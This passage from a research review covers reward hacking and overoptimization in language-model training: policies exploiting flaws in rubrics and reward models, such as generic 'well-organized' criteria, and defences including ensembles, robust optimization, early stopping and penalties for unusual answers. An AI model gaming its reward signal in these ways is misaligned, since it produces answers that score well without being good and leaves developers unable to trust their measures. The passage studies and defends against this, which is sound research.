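This is only indirect evidence that the repaired rubrics resist gaming. Each run scored about 48,000 answers, compared with about a million in the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, and the researchers did not track whether the training judge's scores diverged from those of a stronger judge. A long training run may expose loopholes that the attacking model missed. The model that confirms the flaws can also make mistakes, which then become part of the rubric.

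The method takes several rounds of model calls for each question, but the developer runs them only once. It also preserves the most transparency of the methods here, because it produces a short, fixed list that a person can read before training begins, together with the flawed answers that explain each change.

### One short list for all questions

Even with only four or five criteria per question, 2,000 questions require about 9,000 criteria, which few people will read in full. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (*Health-SCORE*, 2026) reduced physician-written criteria from HealthBench to 29 that apply across many health questions. They used a computer to group criteria with similar meanings, corrected the groups by hand and wrote one criterion for each group. During training, a language model selects the criteria relevant to each question. The answer gains a point for each desirable feature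 it has and loses one for each undesirable feature, such as made-up patient details.

Models trained this way scored higher on the physicians' original rubrics for conversations not used in training, and on a separate Chinese collection. A doctor could review all 29 criteria in a few minutes, but the selection step adds another judgment that nobody can fully inspect.

A shared list also lets the policy optimize against the same criteria across questions. *Rubric Dropout* attributes part of the gaming it observed to generic criteria such as "well-organized", because a policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy summary can earn those points every time.

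## Small reward models learned from preferences

A developer can train a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and use its prediction as the reward instead of writing a rubric. Such a reward model can be small because it has few parameters, but that alone does not make it readable. It can also be small because it is a formula that combines a few named qualities, such as accuracy and level of detail, using weights that a person can check.

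### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, describes the usual method. Developers take a language model, replace the part that chooses the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The training assumes that the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer answer A to answer B:

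P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))),

where R is the score. This is the Bradley–Terry model. If A scores one point more than B, people should choose A 73 percent of the time, and with a lead of two points 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, because only differences count.

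Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that human annotators typically agree on which response is better in only 60 to 75 percent of pairs. A reward model therefore learns partly from labels that another person would have reversed.

### Larger networks hold up better

Finding out when a policy's real quality starts to fall would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, three OpenAI researchers replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which marked the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized a policy against each reward model. They could then compute the gold score of any answer the policy wrote.

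They applied optimization pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy as it is. The policy writes n answers to a question, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. To measure how far the chosen answers had moved from what the starting policy would normally write, the researchers used the KL divergence, the average over the new answers of

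ln(probability under the new policy / probability under the starting policy).

For best-of-n this equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β ln d).

In the first curve, α is how fast the gold score rises at the start, and β is how fast the reward model's flaws reduce the gain. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. The whole gain is gone at d = 5. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it to d = 5. Reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers per question, so in practice nobody would see the decline. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers,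 and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so policies trained on larger reward models reached a higher peak. More data helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Two reward models that predicted unseen comparisons equally well also seemed to hold up about equally well, whatever their mix of size and data. The researchers call this weak evidence, but it suggests that a small network fails sooner because it is a less accurate measure. Accuracy on ordinary answers is still an unreliable guide when the reward models are of different kinds. The two judges in the medical rubric experiments agreed with experts about equally well before training and differed greatly during it.

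The policy's size made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, since it started better, but the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point only made training stop sooner and did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. The researchers also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting a reinforcement learning run into k rounds and training a new reward model for each would add β × d × ln k to the final gold score, but they did not test this.

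They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart's law, in which the policy ends up writing answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. They did not expect adversarial effects from models as weak as theirs, and warn that the curves may no longer hold once policies can produce them. Their policies were versions of GPT-3, so the warning applies to any current model.

Later experiments produced the same rise and fall in other settings. Coste and colleagues reproduced it with open models, including when they deliberately reversed a quarter of the labels. Larger reward models again did better. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) replaced the gold model with the correct answers to reasoning problems. As the policy wrote more solutions to each school mathematics problem, up to 512, the share of correct selections rose and then fell. On a harder collection of reasoning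 tasks, it fell almost to zero.

The decline is common but not universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimized imperfect rewards in thousands of small artificial environments where they could calculate the true reward exactly. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments.

### A formula with fourteen weights

All of these reward models are opaque, whatever their size. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, tested a readable alternative. A language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 qualities, such as whether it is factually correct, detailed enough or too long. The answer's length is a fourteenth feature. After converting the features to a common scale, the researchers add them up with weights λ:

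R = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λ₁₄r₁₄.

Logistic regression chooses the weights that best fit people's preferences under the Bradley–Terry formula. Training fits 14 numbers, while the ordinary reward model used for comparison has 3 billion parameters. The design resembles Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, in which doctors coded the features and a regression combined them.

In one of the paper's examples, someone asks what they can create with the programming language Java. One answer is a full sentence about designing applications, and the other is the single word "Robots". The table shows the five ratings the paper gives for this pair.

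| Quality | Weight | Sentence | "Robots" | Lead for the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.246 | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Readable | 0.184 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Detailed enough | 0.235 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Factually correct | 0.187 | 1.69 | −0.57 | 0.42 |
| Considers the context | 0.043 | 2.12 | −0.24 | 0.10 |
| **Total, before rounding** | | | | **0.93** |

Based on these five qualities alone, a lead of 0.93 means a 72 percent chance that people prefer the sentence. Nearly half of the lead comes from factual correctness. An ordinary reward model can't provide this kind of explanation.

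The weights are hard to interpret because they depend on which model supplied the ratings. With ratings from GPT-3.5, the weight was 0.184 on readability and 0.246 on helpfulness. With ratings from a smaller model, Flan-T5, those weights were −0.120 and 0.037. Most of the ratings are positively correlated, so the regression can raise one weight and lower another with little loss of accuracy. This is harmless for prediction, as Dawes found with unit weights, but in training, a negative weight on readability would reward the policy for writing less readably whenever its other ratings didn't fall.

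Go and colleagues compared the formula with a fine-tuned version of Flan-T5 that outputs a single score. They first repeated the gold-model experiment with best-of-n sampling to check whether the gold score kept rising with the reward as n grew. They then had Claude 2 compare the answer each reward scored highest out of 16 with a random answer from the same 16.

| Reward model | Correlation with gold, assistant dialogues | Correlation with gold, forum posts | Wins, assistant dialogues | Wins, forum posts |
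|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, rated by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Formula, rated by Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Fine-tuned Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The formula held up much better than the network. It was also stable, in that two formulas fitted to separate halves of the data gave similar scores even to answers that one of them had picked out of 256. About 500 comparisons were enough for this, or 36 per feature, well above the 15 to 20 that Dawes recommended.

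But most of the advantage seems to come from the model that supplies the ratings. With Flan-T5 as the rater, a single rating for helpfulness won 70.7 percent of comparisons on the assistant dialogues, six features won 75.4 percent, and all 14 won 74.2 percent. The standard errors are around 3 percentage points, so the number of features made no clear difference. The fine-tuned network won only 58.8 percent. Go and colleagues suggest that it had too few comparisons to learn from, while the rater could draw on what it had learned in its original training. The results also improved steadily as they increased the rater's size from 80 million to 3 billion parameters.

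Only the last step of this reward is simple, so a policy could still exploit the large model that produces the ratings, as policies exploited the judges that apply medical rubrics. The experiment hardly tested this, because the researchers used best-of-n sampling and did not train a policy on the formula. Best-of-n only chooses among answers the starting policy already writes, so it can't build up a new habit over many questions. They generated at most 256 answers to each of 100 questions, and only 16 when GPT-3.5 was the rater, so the best figures in the table come from the weakest optimization pressure.

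### Weights that depend on the question

ArmoRM, one of the learned reward models that Viswanathan and colleagues compared with checklists, also scores named qualities. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it from a language model with 8 billion parameters. A linear layer on top of the model predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network reads the question and decides how much each rating should count, because safety matters more for a question about weapons than for one about algebra. The score is

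R = g₁r′₁ + g₂r′₂ + … + g₁₉r′₁₉,

where the weights g are never negative and add up to 1.

Most of the ratings tended to be higher for wordier answers. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each rating, r′ = r − λ × verbosity, and chose λ so that the corrected rating no longer correlated with verbosity in a large collection of answers. A policy in training may write much longer answers than those in the collection, and the correction could then be too weak or too strong.

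ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better of two answers. An ordinary reward model based on the same language model scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Using readable ratings therefore did not reduce accuracy here. Because the weights depend only on the question, the comparison between two answers to the same question is also a plain weighted sum. But the network that sets the weights has about 6 million parameters, so a developer can see that safety got a large weight on a question without seeing why.

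Wang and colleagues argue that scores with readable parts help prevent reward hacking. For example, if 60 percent of an answer's score comes from its length, the developer can remove length from the score. Wang and colleagues did not test ArmoRM under optimization. In Viswanathan and colleagues' comparison, which applied little pressure, ArmoRM improved results on fewer benchmarks than the opaque Skywork model did, so there is no sign that the named ratings made it a safer reward.

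### Contributions and causes

To repair a score in this way, a developer has to know which part of the model produced it. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested on Skywork and ArmoRM an obvious method for finding that part. Each model has 64 internal components, two in each of 32 layers. Every component adds to a running total, and the score is a linear function of the final total, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per component.

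Nadaf then took a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question, replaced one component's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one, and measured how much the score changed. If contributions reflected causal effects, replacing the components with the largest contributions would change the score most. The rank correlation between contribution and score change averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, the last layers made the largest contributions, but replacing them had almost no effect, while replacing a component in the first layer changed the score by 30 points.

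For example, suppose an early component passes the number 1 to a later one, which multiplies it by 5 and adds the result to the score. The early component adds nothing to the score directly and the later one adds 5, yet removing either reduces the score to 0. If a third component takes over when the later one is removed, the score doesn't change.

The evidence is thin, since Nadaf tested only three pairs of answers per model. It also concerns the inside of a network, whereas Go and colleagues use a formula in which raising one rating by a point changes the score by exactly that rating's weight. However, the formula doesn't explain why the language model gave the answer that rating.

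### Preparing for the worst weights

If the features are right but the weights are uncertain, a developer can train a policy to do well under every plausible set of weights. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the developer's proxy reward has a known correlation r with the true reward on the behavior of an existing *reference policy*. They look for the policy with the best worst-case result over all rewards that have this correlation with the proxy. The linear version considers only weighted sums of known features with no negative weights.

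Suppose the features are detail (x₁) and accuracy (x₂), which are uncorrelated and measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The proxy is 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.8. If the true reward is also a weighted sum of these features, on the same scale as the proxy, it must be either x₁, which is detail alone, or 0.28x₁ + 0.96x₂, which is mostly accuracy.

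| | Detail | Accuracy | Proxy | If detail alone counts | If mostly accuracy counts | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 4 | −2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Policy B | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Training on the proxy favors policy A, which may be worse than the reference policy. The robust method chooses policy B, which is better than the reference policy either way. In this example the worst case equals

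r × p − √(1 − r²) × s,

where p is the proxy score and s is the size of the change in behavior that the proxy score doesn't reflect, s = √(x₁² + x₂² − p²). Policy A has an s of 4, and policy B has an s of only 0.2. The general version of the method, which assumes nothing about features, maximizes an expression of the same form, with a measure of the overall distance between the two policies in place of x₁² + x₂². In Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues had to measure how easily people could fake each feature before they could choose safer weights. This method needs no such costs, but it does need a value for r.

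Liu and colleagues compared both versions with ORPO, an earlier method that penalizes any departure from the reference policy. In a traffic simulation, the proxy rewarded speed, while the true reward counted travel time. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out political costs. The reference policy scores 0 in the table. One kind of worst case uses the proxy's features, and the other uses the true reward's features.

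| Method | Traffic: true reward | Traffic: worst case, proxy's features | Traffic: worst case, true features | Pandemic: true reward | Pandemic: worst case, proxy's features | Pandemic: worst case, true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 16.9 | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.0 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Robust, general | 12.7 | −0.06 | −0.06 | 1.3 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Robust, linear | 16.5 | 0.20 | −0.12 | 3.7 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

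The linear version is the only one that beats the reference policy in the worst case, and it loses little or no true reward. But its worst case turns negative when the true reward depends on a feature the developer left out. The method protects much better against wrong weights than against missing features, and missing criteria seem to have caused much of the damage from medical rubrics.

Its results also depend on r, which nobody has a principled way to choose. In the traffic simulation, the general method's policies did far worse in the worst case when trained with an r of 0.9 than with an r of 0.3.

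The worst-case weights should show a developer which feature is most open to abuse. In the traffic simulation, acceleration had the largest weight and the distance between cars had almost none while the linear version was training, but for the finished policy, distance had the largest weight and acceleration the smallest. Differences in scaling may explain part of this, but a developer relying on the weights could easily have repaired the wrong feature.

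Liu and colleagues left the linear version out of their language-model test because the reward there was a single score with no features to reweight. The general version raised the worst case in that test from ORPO's −1.84 to −0.10, but its true reward was 5.4, lower than ORPO's 8.3.

### Ensembles

Other defences work with opaque reward models too. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points, so that their errors would partly differ. They then used either the lowest of the five scores as the reward, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

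reward = average − λ × variance.

Suppose the five models score an honest answer between 1.9 and 2.1, with an average of 2. Another answer exploits a flaw in one model, so it gets 8 from that model and 1 from each of the other four. Its average is higher, at 2.4, but its lowest score is 1, and the penalty with λ = 0.5 reduces its reward to −1.5. Both methods therefore rank the honest answer higher.

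With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, neither ensemble method showed any overoptimization. Final gold scores were up to about 30 percent higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75 percent higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced the decline in gold scores, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered final quality. Ensembles also added to the gains from larger reward models.

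An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members share, and models trained on the same data are likely to share some. Liu and colleagues included an ensemble in their language-model test and found that it improved only slightly on the reference policy.

### Stopping early and penalizing unusual answers

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why the true reward rises before it falls. In the example with detail and accuracy, suppose the policy starts at zero on both, and an answer has limited room, so detail plus twice accuracy can't exceed 4. Training on the proxy first raises both features until they reach the limit, at 1.6 for detail and 1.2 for accuracy. After that, the proxy can rise only if the policy trades accuracy for detail. When detail reaches 4 and accuracy reaches 0, the proxy has risen from 2.0 to 3.2. If the true reward depends mostly on accuracy, it has fallen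 from 1.6 to 1.1.

In general, a policy may run into many such limits, and each one can turn training in a direction that lowers the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues propose a rule that provably stops training before this can happen. The rule requires the developer to know how far the proxy can differ from the true reward. It can also stop training too soon: if only detail counts in the example, stopping at the limit leaves the true reward at 1.6 when it could have reached 4.

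Yu and colleagues penalize unusual answers instead. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. This network predicts badly for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward. The table shows the percentage of correct selections when choosing from the number of answers that worked best and from 512 answers.

| Selection by | School mathematics, best | School mathematics, 512 | Hard reasoning, best | Hard reasoning, 512 |
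|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline in mathematics. On the harder tasks, ignoring the reward and choosing the most ordinary answer worked best, so using the reward model made the results worse.
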